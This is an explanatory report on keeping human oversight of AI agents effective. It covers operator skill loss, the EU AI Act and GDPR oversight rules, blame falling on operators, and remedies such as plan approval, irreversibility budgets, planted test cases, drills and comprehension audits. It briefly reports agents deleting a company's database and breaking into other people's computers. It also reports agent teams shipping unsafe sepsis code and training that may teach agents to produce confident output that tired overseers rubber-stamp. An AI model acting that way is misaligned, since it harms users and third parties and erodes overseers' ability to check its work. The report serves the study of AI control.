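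On a Google podcast, the host asked Matt Zelesko, the head of Google's SRE teams, about Bainbridge's problem, imagining a machine that hands control back to someone who has no experience and doesn't know what to do. Zelesko agreed that engineers must keep their knowledge of the live systems, but thought it could be a few levels higher than it is now. He expects AI to help by teaching them the architecture and keeping the information they need at hand. As a precedent, he said that over the past five years Google has moved its teams onto shared tools for releases, monitoring and incidents. An SRE who supports YouTube can now also support Workspace, Google's office software, because knowing the common tools makes up for knowing less about each product.

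That precedent is encouraging, but those engineers still used the tools themselves. What engineers learn from AI is also least reliable when they most need it. At Anthropic, Palcuie worried that a new engineer would believe Claude's recurring misdiagnosis. An engineer who had learned the system from Claude would have even less reason to doubt it.

Google's position also raises a training problem. Engineers can't write good limits without knowing how systems fail, or verify a test answer without knowing which repair was right. Today's SREs learned this through years of responding to incidents. If their successors only design limits, they will need another way to learn it.

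### The case that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further than Bainbridge, arguing that present agent systems degrade human oversight and that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to do it. The overseer reads fluent summaries instead of looking for evidence and approves plans instead of making them, so she gets less practice in judging whether the agent is right. The paper notes that experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

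Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training may teach agents to produce more output like that, which makes careful checking even harder. The mechanism is credible because models learn to flatter users for similar reasons, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it in agents.

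The rest of their evidence is uneven. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, many of which concern different tasks, such as writing essays, or rely on people's own reports of feeling disengaged. Reduced brain connectivity in essay writers is weak evidence of whether an engineer could diagnose an outage. The best support for the general claim comes from studies like those of the pilots and the programmers, but these are more about losing or not learning a skill than about oversight itself.

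Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, they say, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The first point is convincing, but it is a reason to ask people to authorise fewer actions, which Google and Anthropic are already doing.

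The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Mitchell and colleagues also want firm limits on what agents may do without approval, and Google also wants engineers who understand its systems. They disagree about whether people should regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this as one of several remedies, while Google considers it mostly a waste of time.

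### Failures that would show who is right

Google's view would gain support if most of the failures that reach people needed only general measures, such as stopping the agents, undoing the last change or moving traffic elsewhere. An engineer can take these measures without knowing much about the particular service, for example when there is a faulty release in one cluster. If SREs who have never repaired such a service by hand restore it as quickly as those who have, the manual skill wasn't worth keeping. Very fast failures also support Google's view, because only a limit set in advance can stop them.

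Mitchell and colleagues would look right if engineers without hands-on experience did clearly worse at failures where the general measures don't work. For example, the agent might confidently give a wrong explanation that the engineer has to reject, or it might be unavailable because it depends on the service that broke. The second half of the AWS outage was another such failure, since restoring the original service set off a new failure and a careless restart might have made things worse. Slow failures that automation has been hiding, like the online shop's log files, would also count, because someone has to suspect a problem before any alert goes off.

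The evidence so far suggests that Google is right about the skill of carrying out repairs but too optimistic about the skill of diagnosing faults. This evidence includes the pilots' results and the AWS outage, where the engineers' most useful knowledge was of how the systems affected each other. Engineers may well keep such knowledge when they work at a higher level of abstraction, as Zelesko hopes, but nobody has tested whether they can acquire it at that level without first working at the lower one.

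To find out whether its engineers are losing skill, a company would have to give the same hard failures to engineers with different amounts of hands-on experience, ideally in a simulation where the agent is sometimes wrong. Measuring how long engineers take on real incidents isn't enough, because the average also rises when agents take over the easy ones. Suppose a company has 90 easy incidents a month that take an hour each and 10 hard ones that take six hours each. The average is 1.5 hours. If agents take over all the easy incidents, the engineers' average rises to six hours even if nobody has lost any skill.

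For the next few years, the people who take over from Google's agents will mostly be engineers who learned the work by doing it. If they cope well, that will be weak evidence that the engineers Google hires after them will too.

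## Does the law require a person to stay in the loop?

The law doesn't require a person to stay in the loop for most AI agents that run computer systems. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI, but agents that write code or repair servers will usually fall outside that category. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement, but only when they seriously affect a particular person. Neither rule would stop the online shop from letting an agent delete volumes without asking anyone.

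### What the AI Act asks for

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch it for faults
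- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it has done
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months.

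This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. The power to override and stop the system is what they call causal power, and understanding the system is most of what they call epistemic access. But neither article mentions time. A company could give its overseer a stop button and a course on automation bias, and then send her forty requests a day. "Necessary support" might include a reasonable workload, but neither article sets a limit or explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

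The Act also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so someone on the loop may be enough. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face on a street camera. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, who are probably among the most likely users, on the grounds that the double check is disproportionate.

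Some companies are already settling for less than Article 26 requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. The chart shows that someone holds the post, but not whether that person has the training or authority to do the job.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and delayed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in a list of sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

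### Why an operations agent usually falls outside

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, counts eight, including biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure is the most relevant to operators because it includes important digital services, but the Act covers AI in that area only if it serves as a safety component.

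The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from its draft guidelines. An AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load are not, because they have no direct safety function. None of the examples is a coding agent, but an agent that frees disk space is much more like the ticket system than the fire alarm system.

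Even an agent in charge of the DNS records that failed at AWS would probably be outside the category, though this is less certain. The Act includes infrastructure because its failure may endanger life and health on a large scale "and lead to appreciable disruptions" in social and economic life, according to the text reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*. A fourteen-hour cloud outage clearly meets the second half of that description. The guidelines were also open for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, so the final version could define the category differently.

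Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use rather than on how much damage it could do. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, the system would probably be high-risk. A system that decides who receives public benefits probably would be too, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*. This makes sense for a law about people's health, safety and rights, but it means that an agent that could wipe a company's database may not need an overseer.

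Two of the Commission's examples are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid's data is high-risk if it supports decisions on matters such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then only adds to the operator's information. Having a person check the anomalies therefore helps to keep the system out of the high-risk category, where the law would require that person to be competent.

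### Decisions that no human takes part in

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

Deleting a volume isn't a decision about a person, even if it loses a customer's order. But if Claude had closed, on its own, the roughly 4,000 Anthropic accounts it judged fraudulent, their owners might have had a claim under Article 22, depending on how badly the loss affected them.

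A company could get around a literal reading of "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. Regulators have tried to prevent this. European guidance says oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. Both expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant information and to have the authority and competence to disagree.

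They also warn that a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. The agreement rate is a poor test for the same reason that a change board's approval rate is. A careful reviewer will agree with a system 99% of the time if it is right 99% of the time, while one who overrules it at random will look independent.

Two American courts asked for less than the European regulators do. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the program. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Indiana's supreme court had reasoned similarly in 2010. Both courts required that judges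 be free to disagree with the score, but didn't require evidence that they disagree in the right cases.

Green points out a contradiction in the Wisconsin ruling. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it may not change any, courts have no reason to use it.

### When oversight rules make things worse

Green argues more broadly that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All 41 are based on the assumption that people can oversee the algorithms, and he argues that most of the evidence is against this.

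People often defer to a program when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have frequently overruled a program's recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The usual remedies are explanations and training, but explanations can make people trust bad recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

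An oversight rule that doesn't work can still reassure people, so an agency may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise reject. The rule also gives the agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers. Yet he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Something similar could happen at the online shop if a manager let the agent delete volumes because "an engineer approves everything".

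Most of this evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer, but an engineer with a few minutes can check what is on a volume. Green also mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff did overrule many of an algorithm's errors. But Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that his argument also applies to agents, at least when people approve actions quickly.

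Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed overseers can actually oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. The AI Act improves on many of the rules he criticised because it mentions automation bias and requires competent overseers, but Articles 14 and 26 don't explicitly require this kind of test.

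### Taking the blame for the machine

The title of Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is a name for what happened to the Detroit officers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers mostly attributed the accident to human error.

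Elish uses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, to explain how rules can produce this result. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots responded wrongly. Under American certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Even if the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can have failed under those standards. The same objection applies to an approval gate, which works as designed if it shows the engineer a request and waits for her answer, whether or not the request contains what she needs to know.

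In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off while Uber's software drove. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a video. She may well have deserved some of the blame, but she hadn't turned off the emergency braking. When Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges, and the local police chief had said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault.

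Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands too quickly, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had months to trace it to the software before the public heard about it. Blame seems more likely to fall on an operator when an accident is sudden and public and she appears to have had a chance to prevent it, as an engineer who clicked "approve" would.

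Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often it applies. She was also studying public perceptions rather than legal liability. The AI Act places oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. That should make it harder for a company to avoid a penalty by blaming its engineer, though the company could still fire the engineer.

### Does accountability make people check?

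The main reply to Green and Elish is that somebody has to be answerable. An engineer who will have to explain a bad deletion has a reason to read the request properly, and she may refuse to approve anything until her employer gives her better information.

The evidence on whether accountability makes operators more careful is mixed. In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights on which the automation could mislead them. Telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may be that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

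In a university thesis, however, Wilkins cites other studies in which accountability reduced some biases and improved performance, including later work by three of the same researchers. Wilkins also notes that little of the research on accountability concerns people working with automation.

If the feeling matters more than the formal rule, naming an overseer in a document won't do much by itself. The pilots also tended to remember seeing instrument readings that they had expected but that hadn't been there. An overseer may therefore be honestly mistaken about what she checked, which is a good reason to keep the logs that Article 26 requires.

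The more important part of the reply concerns how organisations behave, and none of this research tests that. Accountability seems most useful when it falls on someone who can change the system. The engineer at the online shop can read more carefully, but she can't add a 48-hour undo to the host's interface or reduce the number of requests she gets. Her manager or the hosting company could. Google follows this principle when it sends excess toil back to a service's developers, who can change the service.

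### The Manchester Compact

In late 2026, the EU had just delayed its oversight duties for the sensitive areas by sixteen months, while Britain was asking for a new international agreement on human control. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister wanted to use Britain's turn leading the G20 group of large economies to broker the agreement.

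Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
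- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first part describes people on the loop. It comes closer than the GDPR's wording to calling for real oversight capacity, because its goal includes people being able to tell that something is wrong. But Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement, so an agreement could put firm limits on AI companies' research without affecting whether an engineer at the online shop reads a deletion request.

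The promise may also be hard to keep. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards, which could define "step in" precisely enough for outsiders to test.

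### The post, the right or the capacity

The GDPR's wording protects little more than the existence of a human role, because a company can formally comply by having someone take part in the decision. Regulators' guidance goes further and protects that person's right to disagree. The AI Act will protect the right to decide more clearly, because it requires that overseers have the power to override and stop a system. It also describes the capacity they need to use that right, but gives no way to measure whether they have it.

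How much protection this gives will depend on what the authorities accept as proof once the duties apply. The Act will protect the post if they accept an organisational chart, and it could also protect the capacity if they ask companies to show that their overseers catch planted errors. Operators of coding and infrastructure agents will mostly have to rely on their employers for all three.

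## What keeps human oversight working as its tasks are automated?

Human oversight works best when people make a few important decisions with enough time for each, and when somebody regularly checks that they can still catch mistakes. The law leaves most of this to employers, so it matters how much time each measure takes. Reviewing plans and irreversible actions instead of every command saves time. Planted test cases, drills and tests of understanding add work, and there is little direct evidence yet that they work for people who supervise AI agents.

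### Fewer and larger decisions

Suppose an engineer has 60 minutes a day to supervise agents, and they send her 300 permission prompts a day. She has 12 seconds for each, which is enough to read a command but not to find out what is on a storage volume. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can do 20 a day. Unless she can guess which commands are dangerous, she will properly check only about one in 15 of the dangerous ones.

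If the agents send her six plans instead, she has ten minutes for each. She can ask an agent why it thinks the storage is unused, or check herself. Users of Claude Code seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them.

But a plan leaves out the details. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in one of the commands that follow. The engineer therefore also needs to approve irreversible actions one at a time. If 0.8% of the 300 actions are irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its study of agents, that adds two or three requests a day:

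| What she reviews | Requests a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 300 | 12 seconds |
| Plans only | 6 | 10 minutes |
| Plans and irreversible actions | 6 plans, 2 or 3 actions | 8 minutes per plan, about 5 per action |

The option in the last row looks like the best use of her hour. Agents that manage servers probably take more irreversible actions than average, but even at ten a day she would have more than a minute for each.

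Software can enforce this division. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that run computer clusters. In a development copy of the system, the agent can make changes freely but needs approval to delete anything. In the live system, it can read anything and propose any change, but it needs approval to make one. It can't delete anything there, so a person has to carry out those deletions. Each approval covers one exact command and then expires, so a permission from March couldn't authorise a different deletion in June.

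Making an action reversible may take less work than reviewing it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where they can. Railway's 48-hour undo serves the same purpose.

Many small actions can also add up to serious harm. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget" for this. Every action *a* gets a score *ι(a)* from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent keeps a running total:

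total after *t* actions = *ι(a₁)* + *ι(a₂)* + … + *ι(aₜ)*

When the total score of an agent's actions reaches a limit, or budget, that a commander has set, the agent must stop and ask. If each email to a customer scored 0.05 and the limit was 1, the agent could send 20 before a person had to look. But the total only counts actions the agent has already taken. If deleting a volume scored 1, it would use up the whole budget, but the agent would stop only after the deletion. A budget can therefore supplement approval of single irreversible actions but can't replace it.

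If an agent stops all work while it waits for approval, the delay gives companies a reason to remove the approval requirement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding only the steps that depend on the action under review. The shop's agent could compress old logs while it waited for an answer about the volume.

All these designs depend on somebody sorting actions correctly beforehand, which is hard when the same deletion can be reversible or permanent, as at Railway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also calls the right number of prompts an unresolved research question, since too many lead to mechanical approval, and with too few, a prompt may come only after the damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would let companies relax approval as an agent proves reliable, much as Google does with its autonomy levels.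 That is sensible, but it means the person who still reviews the agent's work will see fewer and fewer mistakes.

### Planted test cases

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

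This doesn't mean that reliable agents are more dangerous, because those people would have missed 35 targets per 1,000 images in the first case and 3 in the second. But the company may be counting on its reviewer to catch 93% of mistakes when she now catches 70%, and she catches so few that nobody can tell her rate has dropped.

Airports deal with this by using software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags. The security officer learns immediately whether an image was planted. Many countries require this practice. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

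How much a score on planted images means depends on how realistic the images are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 planted images, and estimated that 34% had visible flaws or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. An officer could therefore get a good score partly by learning to recognise fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% come from different tests, but the gap is a reason not to treat a score on planted images as the detection rate for real weapons.

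Planted cases may improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary condition, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In the other condition, the researchers added displays to give the students feedback. For half the students, these were 50 displays that all contained a T, scattered among the rest. Students found more of the real Ts with the extra displays than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also searched a little longer before deciding that there was no T.

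In later experiments in the series, students had to look for both Ts and Os, and planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. The benefit seemed to come from expecting the letter to be common, and feedback alone didn't explain it. An engineer shown planted deletions may therefore get better at noticing deletions but not at noticing a script that leaks passwords.

Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated breast screening and compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read planted cases, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With realistic targets, people who got planted cases found more targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report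 a target but were not clearly better at telling one from a harmless spot. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, though with only 13 or 14 first readers in each condition, they could have missed a modest benefit.

It sometimes helps if a person overseeing agents is more willing to refuse. A false alarm takes only a few minutes if she just pauses the agent to look, but alert players of the approval game also blocked many harmless commands. A company would have to count both the harmful commands its overseers approve and the harmless ones they block.

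*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) discusses several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on every decision. Being told "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times teaches people to expect nothing. This suggests giving the engineer feedback on the planted cases but not on every harmless approval.

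Planted cases are much more practical when people make fewer decisions, because fewer have to be planted. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the 50 planted displays raised the share of displays with a target to 25%. To reach 25%, a company would have to add 100 planted prompts to 300 real ones a day, but only two planted plans to six real ones. The person reviewing the plans would spend a quarter of her reviewing time on fakes, which is a lot but feasible.

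Two a day would also give a usable measure of her detection rate. After three working weeks she would have seen 30. If she caught 24, her measured rate would be 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. A company that only wanted the measurement could plant far fewer and pool the results across a team.

The software must discard a planted command even if the operator approves it, as Anthropic's did in its experiment. It must also identify the fake cases afterwards, or she may dismiss a real emergency as another test. Most of this research is about spotting shapes in pictures. Judging a plan takes knowledge of the system, so alertness won't help an operator who doesn't know what the volume is for.

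### Drills and failure tests

Engineers used to get that knowledge from handling incidents, and automation leaves them fewer to handle. Suppose agents resolve 99% of the 120 incidents a month that one on-call position could otherwise handle. Six engineers sharing the remaining 1.2 a month would each handle one every five months. Requiring every engineer to spend a minimum amount of time on call would keep them familiar with the tools and alerts, but on most shifts they would have no incidents to handle.

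Drills can give engineers practice when real incidents are missing. A colleague describes a real or invented outage, the engineer says what she would check and do, and the colleague tells her what she would find. This requires only time and exercises diagnosis, but the findings come from the colleague's understanding of the system rather than from the system itself.

In a deliberate failure test, engineers shut down a real server or cut a real connection to see whether the service survives. In Catchpoint's 2026 survey, 17% of respondents said their organisation regularly ran such tests on live systems, and another 35% said it did so occasionally. A third said it never had. Fear of causing an outage is probably part of the reason, since 45% described their organisation's tolerance for planned failures as low or very low.

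Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote the foreword to Catchpoint's report, recommends combining these tests with heavy traffic. Some systems stay broken after the original fault is gone, and he thinks these failures cause the longest outages. AWS's overloaded server manager seems to have failed this way, and a team that had seen that failure in a test would have had an advantage.

These tests mainly show whether the system can recover. If an agent restores the service in two minutes, the test succeeds but the engineers learn very little. To give them practice, the company has to switch the agent off during the test, or have it give a plausible but wrong diagnosis and see who objects. The wrong diagnosis is closer to what engineers should worry about, because they may not realize that the agent has failed. On a scheduled day without AI, an engineer would at least know that she had no help,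 as the doctors in the colonoscopy studies did.

Drills can become stale, as may have happened when the airline pilots practiced with puzzling instruments. A team that rehearses the same database failure every quarter will get good at handling that failure, but not necessarily others.

Half a day a month for each member of a six-person team adds up to about 24 hours of work a month, and more if the team has to write the scenarios. Many companies don't provide even that much time. Only 6% of Catchpoint's respondents had protected time for learning, and 41% spent two hours or less a month on it. The survey doesn't show whether organisations that run failure tests recover faster. If they do, the reason may be that they are better run, not that they run the tests.

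### Tests of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should first decide the minimum an overseer has to understand, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It consists of three abilities: finding faults in the AI's output, reconstructing the reasoning under time pressure without help, and recognising when the work should stop. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. An engineer, for example, needs to know what the system assumes and how it fails, but doesn't need to remember programming syntax.

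One proposal is to test people regularly without AI, for example by planting a bug and asking an engineer to find it. If people fall short, the company would change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. These options are useful because training won't always solve the problem.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of declining gradually. They argue for this but offer no experiment, and it isn't obviously true. An engineer who understands 70% of a system might still catch most faults. The checks would be worth doing either way, but without a sharp threshold, someone would have to choose the pass mark.

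Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for companies that develop the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and study its code and records. They give the people responsible short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must be able to explain the work, even if agents wrote every line.

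The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. The auditors want staff to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its decisions, and to know the results well. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer each important question.

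The auditors give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass gives the team a deadline to fill a gap in something less important. After a failure, the team must stop developing the work, and the company can't release anything that depends on it until the auditors confirm the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release and have to undo earlier releases. A team that never turns up faces the same restrictions as one that fails, and an appeal doesn't lift them.

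The auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share *f* of a company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case, but if *f* is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A modest programme would therefore detect a general loss of understanding but could easily miss a single team that no longer understands its work, unless the auditors also look for warning signs such as thin documentation.

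Nobody has tried these audits on a real company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 150 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 auditor hours per audit. That seems affordable for a company that spends billions on computing, but not for the online shop. The shop's manager could still use the basic idea by asking the engineer, without warning, what is on each volume and how she would restore it.

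One objection is that staff could cram for the audits. The short notice and follow-up questions should limit this, and an engineer who crams successfully at least understands the work afterwards. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access may also be reluctant to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues would ideally have a regulator require the audits and prevent the company from picking its auditor. They would also forbid companies from punishing individuals for a failure, so that the audits don't create new scapegoats. That protection may be hard to maintain when one team's bad answers have delayed a major release.

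More basically, a good explanation may not predict a good intervention. The engineer might describe the storage layout perfectly in an audit and still approve the wrong deletion when it is her fortieth request of the day. Planted cases test whether she uses the knowledge that the audit checks for. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, if the pilot found no gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy. Auditing a team on some work it is known not to understand would help to distinguish the two.

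### One person in charge

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens when responsibility is spread over a team, although their teams consisted of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

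A single agent usually gave more weight to preventing harm than a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In a task that involved writing a program to detect sepsis, the team using Claude Mythos Preview produced a program with a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour by testing one agent.

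The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Their estimates for the sepsis task, across all five models, were:

| Change to the ordinary team | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Add a group chat | +13 points (may be chance) |
| Manager writes a safety document | +15 points |
| Name one agent as safety lead | +26 points |
| Safety lead and safety document | +32 points |
| Replace the team with a single agent | +24 points |

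The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file to ensure it. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

The single agent's advantage over teams seems to have come mostly from team members keeping to their own part of the job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the advantage on the sepsis task, though the connection was weaker for the news recommender. Another AI model identified the behaviours from the agents' records. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement, but it had to support each finding with a quotation.

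All the agents were Claude models. Because the goals conflicted, a safer program was also more expensive, and the lead didn't find a way to avoid that tradeoff. A human safety lead would probably have a similar effect, with fewer dangerous releases and more delays.

The general lesson may well carry over to people, since Srinivasan and colleagues took diffusion of responsibility from research on human bystanders and organisations. Railway, PocketOS and the coding agent each contributed to the loss of the database, and none of them was responsible for asking whether one request could wipe everything. Naming a person to ask that question takes very little effort. That person would need the authority to change other teams' work or stop a release, because the agents' lead had it too.

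The size of the effect probably won't carry over. An agent can read eight programmers' code in minutes and doesn't worry about annoying colleagues. A person responsible for the work of a thousand agents can't read it all, and she could end up as Elish's moral crumple zone. One reasonable arrangement is to make an agent the safety lead in each team and have it report to a person who decides what is safe enough. The lead agent could have blind spots, so she would still need to test it with planted cases.

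### Who has a reason to pay

Companies have good reason to reduce prompts, as the first measure proposes, because fewer prompts save their engineers' time and AI companies sell more when their agents interrupt less. They have less reason to adopt the measure's other half, careful review of irreversible actions, because the review causes delays and the accidents it prevents are hard to see.

Whether drills save more than they cost depends mostly on the size of the company. Suppose a team spends 24 hours a month on drills at $100 an hour, or about $29,000 a year, and the company has a 10% chance each year of a serious outage. To pay for themselves, drills would have to cut the expected loss by 58%, a large reduction, if the outage would cost $500,000, but by only 3% if it would cost $10 million. A cloud provider should therefore run drills, while it makes sense for its small customers to rely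 on the provider. Many companies haven't done this calculation. Only 22% of respondents to Catchpoint's survey said that their organisation modelled the cost of outages and used the result in its decisions.

The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. When the online shop loses its orders, its customers are harmed too, and when an AI company's agents break into somebody else's computers, the owners of those computers are harmed. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such harm.

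Planted cases and audits can also produce bad news for the manager who has to approve them. If she learns that her reviewers miss most dangerous actions, she has to slow down the agents, pay for something better, or explain later why she did neither. An untested approval gate is cheaper and looks just as good to a customer. Engineers also have little reason to volunteer for these checks if their employer rewards them for output. Lin and colleagues list such rewards among the ways that the checks turn into box-ticking.

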